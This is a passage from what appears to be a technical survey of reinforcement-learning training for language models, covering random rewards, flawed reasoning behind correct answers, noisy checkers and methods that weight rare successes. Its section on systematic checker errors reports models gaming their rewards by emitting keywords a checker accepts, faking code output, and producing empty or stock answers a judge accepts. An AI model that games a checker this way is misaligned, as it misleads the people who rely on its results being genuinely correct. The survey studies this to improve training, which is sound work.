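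Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They measure how much advantage correct answers lose when random rewards replace true ones. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total advantage of 3, before division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this total by 3 on average, which leaves an average of zero, and the average is zero for any number of correct answers. Their account can explain why results vary less for stronger models, but not why those models should improve on average.

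Other researchers explain the gains from random rewards by what the model had already learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen test questions during pretraining, and that only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorized answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training prompts matter too. Qwen2.5-Math improved when it trained on mathematics questions with random rewards, but hardly improved on the MATH test when the prompts were general conversations.

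Memorized answers can't explain every gain, because Mao and colleagues also saw large improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems. Some of those runs never reached the clipping limits, which is further evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

### The average run and the best run

Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics in the data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, first on responses from one checkpoint and then on responses from the other. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs of 500 updates.

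| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The standard error of the average is at least four points, so the result is compatible with luck having no average effect, even though it greatly improved one run.

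When the mid-training checkpoint trained on its own responses, the gain was more widespread, averaging 11.7 points even without the best run. This is consistent with a zero average gradient because noise alone can change average behaviour, and Mao and colleagues show that the change can help or harm performance. Adam and an extra term in their loss can also make the average update differ from zero.

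In experiments with fresh responses, the effect of training on random rewards depended heavily on the starting checkpoint. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. At the checkpoint with the largest gain, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. If random rewards generally improved models, the results should have been more consistent.

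The way they measured accuracy may enlarge these changes. They took the most likely token at each step, so a small shift in probability can change an entire answer. If there are two ways to start an answer and the probability of the better one rises from 49% to 51%, the model goes from never using it to always using it.

The prompts also affected which behaviour could grow. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint on them with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23% in any test during training. The rewards were unrelated to correctness in both cases, so the useful behaviour must have come from what the model already knew and what the instruction brought out.

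A developer can take advantage of this variation by running the training several times and keeping the best run. But finding the best run requires testing against correct answers, so the selection adds information that the random rewards didn't provide.

True rewards had a much more consistent effect. They raised the checkpoint from the end of pretraining by 79.5 points on average, and its four runs all finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. With random rewards and fresh responses, the same checkpoint gained 4.3 points on average. Ways of answering that succeed more often have an advantage that can outweigh the noise in every run, while habits that don't affect success change only by chance.

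## How often correct answers are lucky, and whether training removes them

If sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, training should gradually replace flawed reasoning with sound reasoning. Two theoretical papers derive this result for GRPO, but researchers who checked models' written reasoning found slower progress. Many correct answers still rest on mistakes late in training, and in one run the share of such answers hardly changed.

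### Why sound reasoning should gain ground

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, divide a model's solutions into those with correct and complete reasoning and those without. Write α for the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β for the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c for the share of solutions with sound reasoning. The average reward on the prompt is then

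μ = cα + (1 − c)β.

In a very large group, the mean reward is close to μ and the standard deviation is close to a fixed number σ. Subtracting μ from each success rate and dividing by σ gives the average GRPO advantages:

sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −c(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones. For the coding agent, careful attempts are the sound class, α is 0.6, β is 0.3 and c is 0.8. The average advantage is then +0.12 for careful attempts and −0.48 for reckless ones.

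The proof assumes a large group, but by the earlier argument for binary rewards, the average advantages have the same signs at any group size. In groups of eight, they are +0.11 and −0.45.

Training doesn't always raise the share of sound reasoning steadily, though Wen and colleagues conclude that it does. Suppose 1% of attempts are careful and succeed 60% of the time, 60% use a shortcut that works 30% of the time, and 39% always fail. Careful attempts succeed far more often than the rest, which average 18%. But if each style has its own logit, one exact gradient step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the careful share from 1% to 0.99%. The shortcut's logit rises faster because the shortcut is far more common, as in the earlier example of a policy that was rarely careful.

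The condition that α exceeds β can also fail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned mistaken habits in pretraining that happen to produce right answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce those habits.

### The same result for a noisy checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study checkers that make random mistakes. The true-positive rate is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Their difference, J, is the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model p changes at the rate

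−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below zero. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning without reversing it. For example, J equals 1 − 2ε for the earlier checker that reverses each verdict with probability ε.

This is the same theorem as the one about reasoning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The true-positive rate is then α, the false-positive rate is β, and J is α − β.

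Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight, randomly reversing some of the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its average accuracy after 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
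| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The fourth row supports the idea that lucky successes cancel. At the model's initial accuracy, a checker that accepts every right program and 70% of wrong ones gives about 83% of its rewards to wrong programs. Accuracy still rose by 1.8 percentage points, although it also rose by 0.6 points when the rewards carried no information.

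False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, perhaps partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the checker rejects most correct programs, rewards are rare and vary little, so the division enlarges the update more. With groups of eight and a true success rate of 13%, the average update is about 25% larger than when the checker accepts most wrong programs.

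These runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. Many trainers also penalize the policy for moving away from the initial model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a noisier checker permanently leaves more wrong answers.

### How many correct answers rest on mistakes

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check solutions that reached the correct answer, written by three models of different sizes. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of them. This figure comes from solutions the models wrote, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated the odds of a blind guess for their "spurious advantage".

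Ding and colleagues first grouped problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of training. Flawed solutions made up a much smaller share of correct answers on the problems the model solved more often. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked this share during training. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30%.

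If the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, flawed successes grow as fast as sound ones. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while 30% of correct answers stay flawed. Sound successes rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and flawed successes rise from 12% to 24%. If sound reasoning always succeeds, attempts with flawed reasoning fall from 72% to 44%, as the theory predicts. But the success rate of those flawed attempts rises from 17% to 55%, whereas Wen and colleagues expected it to fall. Training would then be selecting the flawed methods that most often reach the right answer.

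The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the 30%. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical when they check reasoning, and object to trivial things such as fractions that aren't fully simplified. If a judge wrongly rejects a fixed fraction of sound solutions, the measured share of flawed ones can't fall below that fraction, however much the reasoning improves.

Wen and colleagues saw more progress when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster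 than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

They also compared the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model caught up in the number of problems it answered correctly at least once. When the judge also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent mathematics competitions. Many of the base model's extra correct answers may therefore be lucky. This also makes the fall in pass@256 that Plyusov and colleagues measured harder to interpret, since some of the lost answers may not have rested on sound reasoning.

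*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that luck can persist on particular problems. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind the trained model's correct answers, and the scores were higher on problems that the model solved more often at the start of training. On a group of hard problems that the model failed to learn, the reasoning behind its correct answers did not meaningfully improve during training.

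### Why flawed reasoning lasts

The theory gives the direction of the average update, but training can move in that direction very slowly. Suppose sound reasoning always succeeds and a single logit controls how often the model uses it. The table shows roughly how many steps along the exact gradient, at a learning rate of 1, it takes to make flawed reasoning rarer.

| Success rate of flawed reasoning | From 50% of attempts to 10% | From 10% to 1% |
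|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | 136 |
| 90% | 133 | 949 |

Flawed reasoning that usually works takes seven times as long to remove as flawed reasoning that usually fails, because the gap between its success rate and that of sound reasoning is a seventh as large. Reducing flawed reasoning from 10% of attempts to 1% also takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 10%. In the second row, the model starts with a success rate of 95%, so about two-thirds of groups of eight initially contain only correct answers and provide no gradient.

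If a flawed method works as often as a sound one on the training problems, the reward doesn't favor either. Rad and colleagues show that when several ways of answering are equally correct, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. A reliable shortcut that starts out more common can therefore displace a proper derivation, even though the average update is unbiased.

Guessing can also persist because the model never samples anything better. In the setting that Rad and colleagues analyse, a correct method that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A real language model gives almost every response some probability, but a method that appears once in a million attempts is unlikely to appear in a training run. Until it does, training can only reinforce the guesses that work most often.

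### Penalizing flawed solutions directly

A trainer that can detect flawed solutions can discourage them even when they reach the correct answer, rather than waiting for them to fail. Ding and colleagues gave such solutions the same reward as wrong ones. Scores on a mathematics competition improved more slowly at first than with ordinary training, but ended significantly higher.

They explain the slow start by calling flawed solutions "stepping stones". Early in training, the model has few fully correct solutions to learn from, and a partly wrong one may still contain useful steps. Their final method therefore gives sound correct solutions a reward of 1, flawed correct ones 0 and wrong ones −1. When wrong solutions outnumber sound ones in a group, the group mean is below zero, so a flawed correct solution has a positive advantage. Its advantage becomes negative once sound solutions outnumber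 wrong ones.

With this reward, the share of flawed solutions fell during training, and scores improved on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test. The detector was a 4-billion-parameter model that added less than 20% to the training time.

However, a model can also exploit rewards for its reasoning. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model wrote down only the steps it was confident about. Skipping the others made its reasoning less reliable, and progress stalled.

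### Averaging over several endings

Qian and colleagues use the rewritten endings described earlier to reduce luck without judging the reasoning. They tested solutions by two 30-billion-parameter models, keeping the first 90% of the reasoning. For short correct solutions to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct. New endings for longer correct solutions were correct more often, so a reward for brevity tends to favour the solutions most likely to be lucky. GRPO's division by length may also favour them, because it gives short successes extra weight.

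The 74% is an average. Every solution might have had a 74% chance of ending correctly, or some might have been certain to succeed and others very unlikely to, so the figure doesn't mean that 26% of the solutions were guesses. In the same test, many wrong answers followed reasoning from which the model could still reach the right one.

Double-rollout training replaces the reward of the original solution with the average result of eight new endings, which averages out most of the luck in the ending before the trainer updates the model. Suppose a model can only guess from some point on, with a 25% chance of being right, and the mean reward in its group is 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, one guess in four succeeds and gets a positive advantage. With eight endings, at least five must succeed for the average to exceed 0.5, which has a probability of only 2.7%.

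For the text before the cut, the new reward has the same expected value as the original but less noise. Before GRPO normalizes the rewards, the average update to that text is therefore unchanged. For the text after the cut, the new reward doesn't depend on how the original solution ended, so on its own it would teach the model nothing on average about how to finish. Qian and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing any solution that has a positive advantage but a wrong answer with one of the correct new versions. Lucky correct answers with low rewards stay in the batch, so training discourages them.

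The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts per prompt | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Double rollout, eight endings | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

Double-rollout training roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text, while using 128 rollouts multiplies the compute for each step by eight. The larger groups brought little or no benefit. They average over more attempts, but each lucky success still gets the full reward.

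The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap between 91.5% and 95.4% is little more than one problem. Qian and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its total score on these same tests. The gains were smaller with a Qwen model, which scored 89.0% on AIME 2026 with GRPO and 90.0% with the method. On coding problems, the method beat ordinary GRPO in three of four comparisons and was almost level in the fourth.

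Where the reasoning is cut determines which lucky successes the method can remove. Keeping 99% of the reasoning gave only 90.6% on AIME 2026, because the kept text often already contained the answer. Keeping 25% or less made the model worse than before training, because the new endings mostly measured how hard the problem was. Even cutting at 90% can't expose a mistake that already leads firmly to the right answer. If a model has misread the picture of the magnets and settled on option B, most new endings will also give B.

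### Making guesses fail more often

Trainers can also change the questions so that flawed reasoning succeeds less often. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the success rate of flawed reasoning on a question with n options as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where λ is the weight of blind guessing and s is the chance that the model picks the right option for a bad reason. More options reduce the second term. More tempting wrong options, called strong distractors, reduce the first, because the model can't find the answer simply by ruling out the absurd choices.

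DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether responses were correct despite flawed reasoning, and people verified its verdicts. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten cut the rate of such responses from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a set of medical questions, replacing weak distractors with stronger ones cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%.

To isolate the strength of the distractors, they trained models on questions with only one wrong option. They measured that option's strength by how often the model being trained chose it when answering wrongly. The table shows accuracy on test questions with ten options.

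| Wrong option used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors clearly hurt, although the strongest did little better than random ones. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt and wrote shorter reasoning. These questions produce silent groups, which contain no failures that training could use to discourage elimination.

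Training on questions with ten options gave even higher accuracy, 58.6% and 50.1%, but this doesn't measure the effect of luck alone. Guo and colleagues found that models do best when the training and test questions have the same number of options.

They also developed a method that repeatedly replaces the weakest distractor with a more tempting one. Compared with training on the original medical questions, it raised average accuracy on five tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results were similar when the models wrote the new distractors themselves.

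### Errors that a model can reproduce

Some undeserved rewards never cancel because they come from systematic checker errors rather than luck. Gupta and Joshi take the distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword. Unlike a random error, a systematic one gives the model something it can learn to produce.

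Egashira and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic, using settings where a perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors in the checker delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and usually still reasoned correctly, but accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

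The rule about J doesn't predict this from the checker's initial error rate, because that rate changes as the model learns. If a checker accepts any answer containing a keyword, and the keyword is rare at first, the checker makes few mistakes early on. Once the model uses the keyword every time, the checker accepts everything, and all groups are silent. With a checker that accepts approximate answers, the false-positive rate approaches 100% by about step 50.

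The outcome depended mainly on how common the keyword was at the start and how often responses containing it were truly correct. Common keywords linked to bad answers made accuracy collapse, while those linked to good answers only stopped it from improving. Rare keywords linked to bad answers usually disappeared. Gupta and Joshi report that a false positive that occurred only half the time didn't spread either.

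*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an error of this kind in code review. A model must say whether a Python function is correct. It can prove a function is buggy by giving an input on which the function fails, but tests can't prove a function is correct. If the tests miss the bug, answering "correct" earns the reward every time. The paper compares two rewards, the "checker" and the "lottery", and finds that training can lead to opposite results even when both rewards have the same expected payoff at the start.

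Models also find such errors when no one has planted them. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model judge accepted stock opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted.

Systematic errors that the model can't trigger, such as wrong entries in an answer key, fall between these cases and pure chance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the wrong entries were the model's own typical mistakes. They lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

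There are also limits to how much random error training can tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The theory about average updates predicts only slower learning in that case.

Occasionally using an accurate checker can limit the damage from errors that a model can exploit. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth step was mostly enough when the faulty checker only stopped accuracy from improving, but they needed one on every second step when the faulty checker made accuracy collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the keyword and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

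## Methods that favour rare successes on purpose

On a hard problem, a success that appears once in a hundred attempts may be a real discovery, and a trainer may want to reinforce it strongly before the model stops producing that approach. Ordinary training doesn't reliably do this. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced correct solutions that had a low probability under the model. The paper suggests that the optimizer is the cause, because the objective itself doesn't favour likely solutions. Training can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces, as the fall in pass@256 showed.

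Several methods give rare successes extra weight. If the weight depends only on how often the model solves a prompt, the reinforcement of lucky successes on that prompt still cancels out. If the weight depends on the size of the reward or on how improbable the response was, that reinforcement may not cancel out within a single prompt.

### At least one success in k tries

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a natural goal when a program can check every attempt and keep a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

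pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) ∇p.

The factor before ∇p is positive, so the average update on a prompt points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient. An attempt changes the outcome only if the other k − 1 all fail, so this objective reinforces only lone successes. Some of these are lucky, but if a careful attempt succeeds twice as often as a reckless one, it is still twice as likely to be the lone success.

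In the original coding-agent example, where the agent acts recklessly 20% of the time, training for pass@8 multiplies the average update of −0.048 by about 0.035. This training still discourages recklessness, but very slowly, because the agent already succeeds at least once in eight tries 99.8% of the time.

### Dividing by the group's mean reward

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides advantages by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If K of the G rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of G/K − 1 and each failure gets −1. A group without a success produces no update.

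The earlier proof for GRPO also works here. Hold the other rollouts fixed and suppose s of them succeeded. The difference between the advantage this rollout gets for succeeding and for failing is G/(s + 1) if s is at least 1, and G − 1 if s is zero. Averaging over s gives the prompt's weight,

w(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)]/p = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(G − 2).

This is always positive, so lucky successes on the prompt cancel. Each term (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the pass@k weight divided by k, so MaxRL maximizes pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 and so on, up to k = G − 1. In very large groups the weight approaches 1/p, which gives the same logarithmic objective as sampling each prompt until it succeeds. Supervised learning on correct answers also has this objective. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this exact match between estimator and objective to a wider family of methods.

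| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | Pass@8 | MaxRL, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.46 | 6.79 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.83 | 5.22 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 1 | below 0.001 | 1.11 |

Unlike GRPO, MaxRL doesn't give extra weight to very easy prompts. F-GRPO's scaling by the failure rate also changes only the weights between prompts.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of success, equals the average log-probability gradient over successful rollouts, so a trainer can follow it by imitating only successes. As with a baseline of zero, failures then contribute nothing to the gradient, and only careful successes offset the reckless ones.

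In the paper's experiments on a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL did better with 16 rollouts per prompt than GRPO did with 128. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with MaxRL, matched or beat those trained with GRPO on single attempts. In seven of eight settings they also had a higher pass@k than both the GRPO model and the untrained one. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, they needed up to about 20 times fewer samples than the GRPO models. But the experiments measured only whether answers were correct, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that some correct answers a model finds only after many attempts rest on unsound reasoning.

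Other evidence for dividing by the mean is weaker. *ANCORA* (2026) divides by the mean but reports that early, uncontrolled runs showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation. Hou also found little difference at small scale.

### A habit that suits eight tries but not one

These methods give hard prompts more weight, so they can teach a model to gamble, as adaptive sampling can. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, gambling cuts the success rate on easy prompts from 90% to 50% and raises it on hard ones from 2% to 10%. The table shows the average update when the model gambles in 20% of rollouts.

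| Objective | Average update to the gambling logit |
|---|---|
| Plain success rate | −0.026 |
| MaxRL, G = 8 | +0.001 |
| MaxRL, G = 16 | +0.036 |
| Pass@8 | +0.040 |

A model should gamble if its user takes eight attempts and can recognize a correct answer. A model that always gambles solves 78% of prompts within eight attempts, compared with 57% for one that is always careful. But if the user takes the first answer, gambling cuts the success rate from 46% to 30%. Pass@k training is therefore risky if users will see only one attempt.

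The benefit of several attempts also depends on a reliable checker. Hou used a checker to choose among 32 answers from an untrained model. A perfect checker raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, but one that reversed 10% of its verdicts raised it only to 53.1%. Training tolerated the same noise because it averages over many verdicts, whereas a single wrong verdict can lead to the selection of a wrong answer.

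### Training for the best score

With graded rewards, a trainer can aim for the highest score among k attempts. This favours options with more variable rewards, even when their average reward is no higher. Suppose a safe option always earns 0.5 and a risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their averages are equal, so the plain policy gradient doesn't favour either. But the best of four safe attempts earns 0.5, while the best of four risky ones earns 0.94 on average.

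The objective can also favour an option with a lower mean. If the risky option scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise, and the policy chooses it 20% of the time, the plain update lowers its logit by 0.032, while training for the best of four attempts raises it by 0.079. The best policy for this objective chooses the risky option 81% of the time. Its best score in four attempts averages 0.78, compared with 0.50 for always choosing the safe option, but its average score on a single attempt is only 0.34. More sampling wouldn't remove this preference, because the update follows the true gradient of its objective.

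Imitating only the top-scoring rollouts has a similar effect. In a large batch where 20% of attempts are risky and 30% of those win, 6% of rollouts earn 1 and 80% earn the safe 0.5. If the trainer keeps the top quarter, risky attempts make up 24% of what the model imitates, up from 20% of the batch. If it keeps the top half, they make up only 12%. In this example, any cutoff stricter than the top 30% makes the risky option more common, because 30% of risky attempts win. With right-or-wrong rewards, imitating every success avoids the problem, because a risky success scores no higher than a safe one.

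### Discounting likely answers

To raise pass@k for large k, *Rewarding the Unlikely* reduces the reward for correct answers that the model is already likely to produce. The reduction is small enough that correctness still determines whether training reinforces or discourages each sample. But the reinforcement of lucky successes may not cancel out, because the size of the reduction can depend on the way of acting that produced the answer.

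Suppose careful attempts succeed 60% of the time and reckless ones 30%, and that careful successes are common enough to lose a fixed share of their reward while reckless successes keep all of theirs. If the discount is 25%, careful attempts still earn more on average, 0.45 compared with 0.30. If it is above 50%, reckless attempts earn more, even though every correct answer still has a positive reward. If reckless attempts succeeded 50% of the time, a discount of only 17% would be enough. The actual discount varies with the other samples, but this example shows how a bonus for rare successes could outweigh a small difference in success rates.

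### The Delightful Policy Gradient

The Delightful Policy Gradient, which Osband introduced in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), weights each action by both its advantage and its probability. It starts from the action's *surprisal*, −log π(a), which is large when the action is improbable. It then multiplies the ordinary update by a gate,

gate = sigmoid(advantage × surprisal / η).

Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight" and sets the temperature η to 1 throughout. The gate is near 1 for a very unlikely success, near 0 for a very unlikely failure, and near one half for an action the policy already expects. The reasoning is that making rare failures rarer achieves little because the policy already avoids them, while making a rare success more common gives the policy more chances to learn from it.

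This asymmetry can prevent the cancellation when success is partly luck. Suppose the coding agent is reckless in only 5% of rollouts, with the same success rates of 30% when reckless and 60% otherwise. The baseline is the average reward, 0.585.

| Rollout | Probability | Advantage | Gate | Plain contribution | Gated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless success | 0.015 | +0.415 | 0.776 | +0.0059 | +0.0046 |
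| Reckless failure | 0.035 | −0.585 | 0.148 | −0.0195 | −0.0029 |
| Careful success | 0.570 | +0.415 | 0.505 | −0.0118 | −0.0060 |
| Careful failure | 0.380 | −0.585 | 0.492 | +0.0111 | +0.0055 |
| Total | | | | −0.0143 | +0.0012 |

The plain update lowers the reckless logit, while the gated update raises it. The gate removes 85% of the effect of reckless failures but only 22% of the effect of reckless successes. Larger batches wouldn't help, because these are averages. The gated average changes sign when the agent is reckless in about 8% of rollouts, so following it would leave recklessness at that level instead of near zero.

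Ignoring failures alone doesn't cause this reversal. As η approaches zero, the gate keeps every rollout with a positive advantage and discards the rest, and the average update in the example would be −0.0059, which has the right sign. At η = 1, the gate treats two equal successes differently because one came from a rarer action.

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, calls the method "deliberately biased" and warns that the baseline and the reward scale can change its average direction. In the example, changing the baseline to zero reverses the sign of the gated update, making it −0.0010. Changing the baseline can't reverse the sign of the plain policy gradient.

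### Tests without noise

The original experiments suggest that the gate is useful when rewards are reliable. In one, a small network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its only feedback was whether each guess was right. The gated method closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradients and supervised learning. The advantage remained with 100 sampled guesses per image, so it didn't come only from lower noise. Part of it came from giving harder images more weight, as MaxRL does for harder prompts.

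In another experiment, small transformers learned to reverse a sequence of tokens. The gated method made fewer errors than REINFORCE, PPO and a method that weights actions by advantage alone, and its lead grew on longer sequences. In both experiments, the same answer to the same input always earned the same reward. Osband also tested the gated method on 28 simulated control tasks, with three runs each, and it matched or beat the best alternative on most of them.

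The theory also leaves out luck in the reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, prove that the gated method eventually finds the best policy when each state has its own logits, and they show why it can be faster. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that began with a 1% chance of choosing the best option needed more than 7,000 ordinary gradient steps to escape a worse one, while the gated method escaped much sooner.

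But the proof assumes the gate receives each action's exact average advantage, not the result of one attempt. Under that assumption, recklessness in the coding-agent example would always have an advantage of −0.285, and the gated update would correctly lower its logit by 0.0044. If a trainer could repeat each attempt many times and apply the gate to the average result, lucky successes would do less harm.

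### Tests with noise

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) calls the problem with lucky successes a "gambling pathology". For example, one option always pays $1, while a slot machine pays $50 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, for an average of $0.50. If the policy plays the machine 5% of the time, the plain update lowers the machine's logit by 0.024 on average, while the gated update raises it by 0.020. Osband also shows that a rule can't distinguish a lucky win from a real breakthrough using only the reward and the action's probability, and would need repeated trials or a learned model of the reward.

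Osband tested this on MNIST by adding zero-mean noise to the reward whenever the network guessed the digit 0. The gated method did better than the ordinary policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Near 1, the gated method collapsed, while the ordinary policy gradient got worse gradually. When noise affected every action equally, both methods declined together.

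*Distributed Friction* includes a milder test, in which a coin toss replaced the reward in 1% of token-reversal attempts. The gated method still made far fewer errors than the alternatives. But this noise was rare and affected all responses alike, so the test doesn't show what happens when one kind of response is a gamble. Osband recommends limiting both advantages and surprisals in practice, and says the method mainly fails through "false delight" caused by noisy rewards, faulty checkers or reward hacking.

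A stricter version, the Kondo gate, saves computation by using only the samples with the highest delight, for example the top 3% of a batch. It nearly matched the full method on MNIST. In the coding-agent example, the gate would keep all the reckless successes in a large batch, an equal number of careful successes and no failures, which would raise the reckless logit by 0.0056. Osband acknowledges that the gate may discard useful evidence about rare catastrophic failures.

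### When a rare success isn't luck

The best defence of these methods is that many tasks have deterministic rewards. In those tasks, an action that succeeds once on a given input will always succeed on it, however rarely the policy tries it. Reinforcing it strongly then makes sense, and the gate has no later failures of it on that input to suppress. In the simplest such case, with one correct action and equally likely wrong ones, Osband proves that the gate leaves the average direction unchanged and only reduces noise.

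A fixed answer key doesn't give a language model this protection at every token. Suppose the first few tokens commit the model to guessing, and the rest determine which answer it guesses. Any given complete answer always earns the same reward, but the opening succeeds only sometimes, because the model samples the remaining tokens at random. If the opening is rare, its gate strengthens the lucky guesses relative to the failed ones, as in the coding-agent example. Osband notes a related problem, that an improbable token in a successful response may have nothing to do with the success.

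Shared parameters create a further problem even when every action has a fixed reward. Mei and Osband describe two equally common situations. An action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, while doing nothing earns 0. One logit controls the action in both, so the model can't learn to use it only where it helps. The plain policy gradient drives the action's probability towards zero. With the gated method, the probability settles at about 11.6%, for an average reward of about −5, because the gate almost removes the correction from the −100 outcome.

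They present this as a limit of their theorem, not as evidence that the method generally fails in neural networks. On MNIST, where all images share one network, the gated method recovered from bad starting points better than the ordinary policy gradient. But the MNIST task doesn't test the danger in their example, because it offers no reckless habit that brings small gains on some inputs and disasters on others.

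## Which gambles a risk-neutral learner still learns to take

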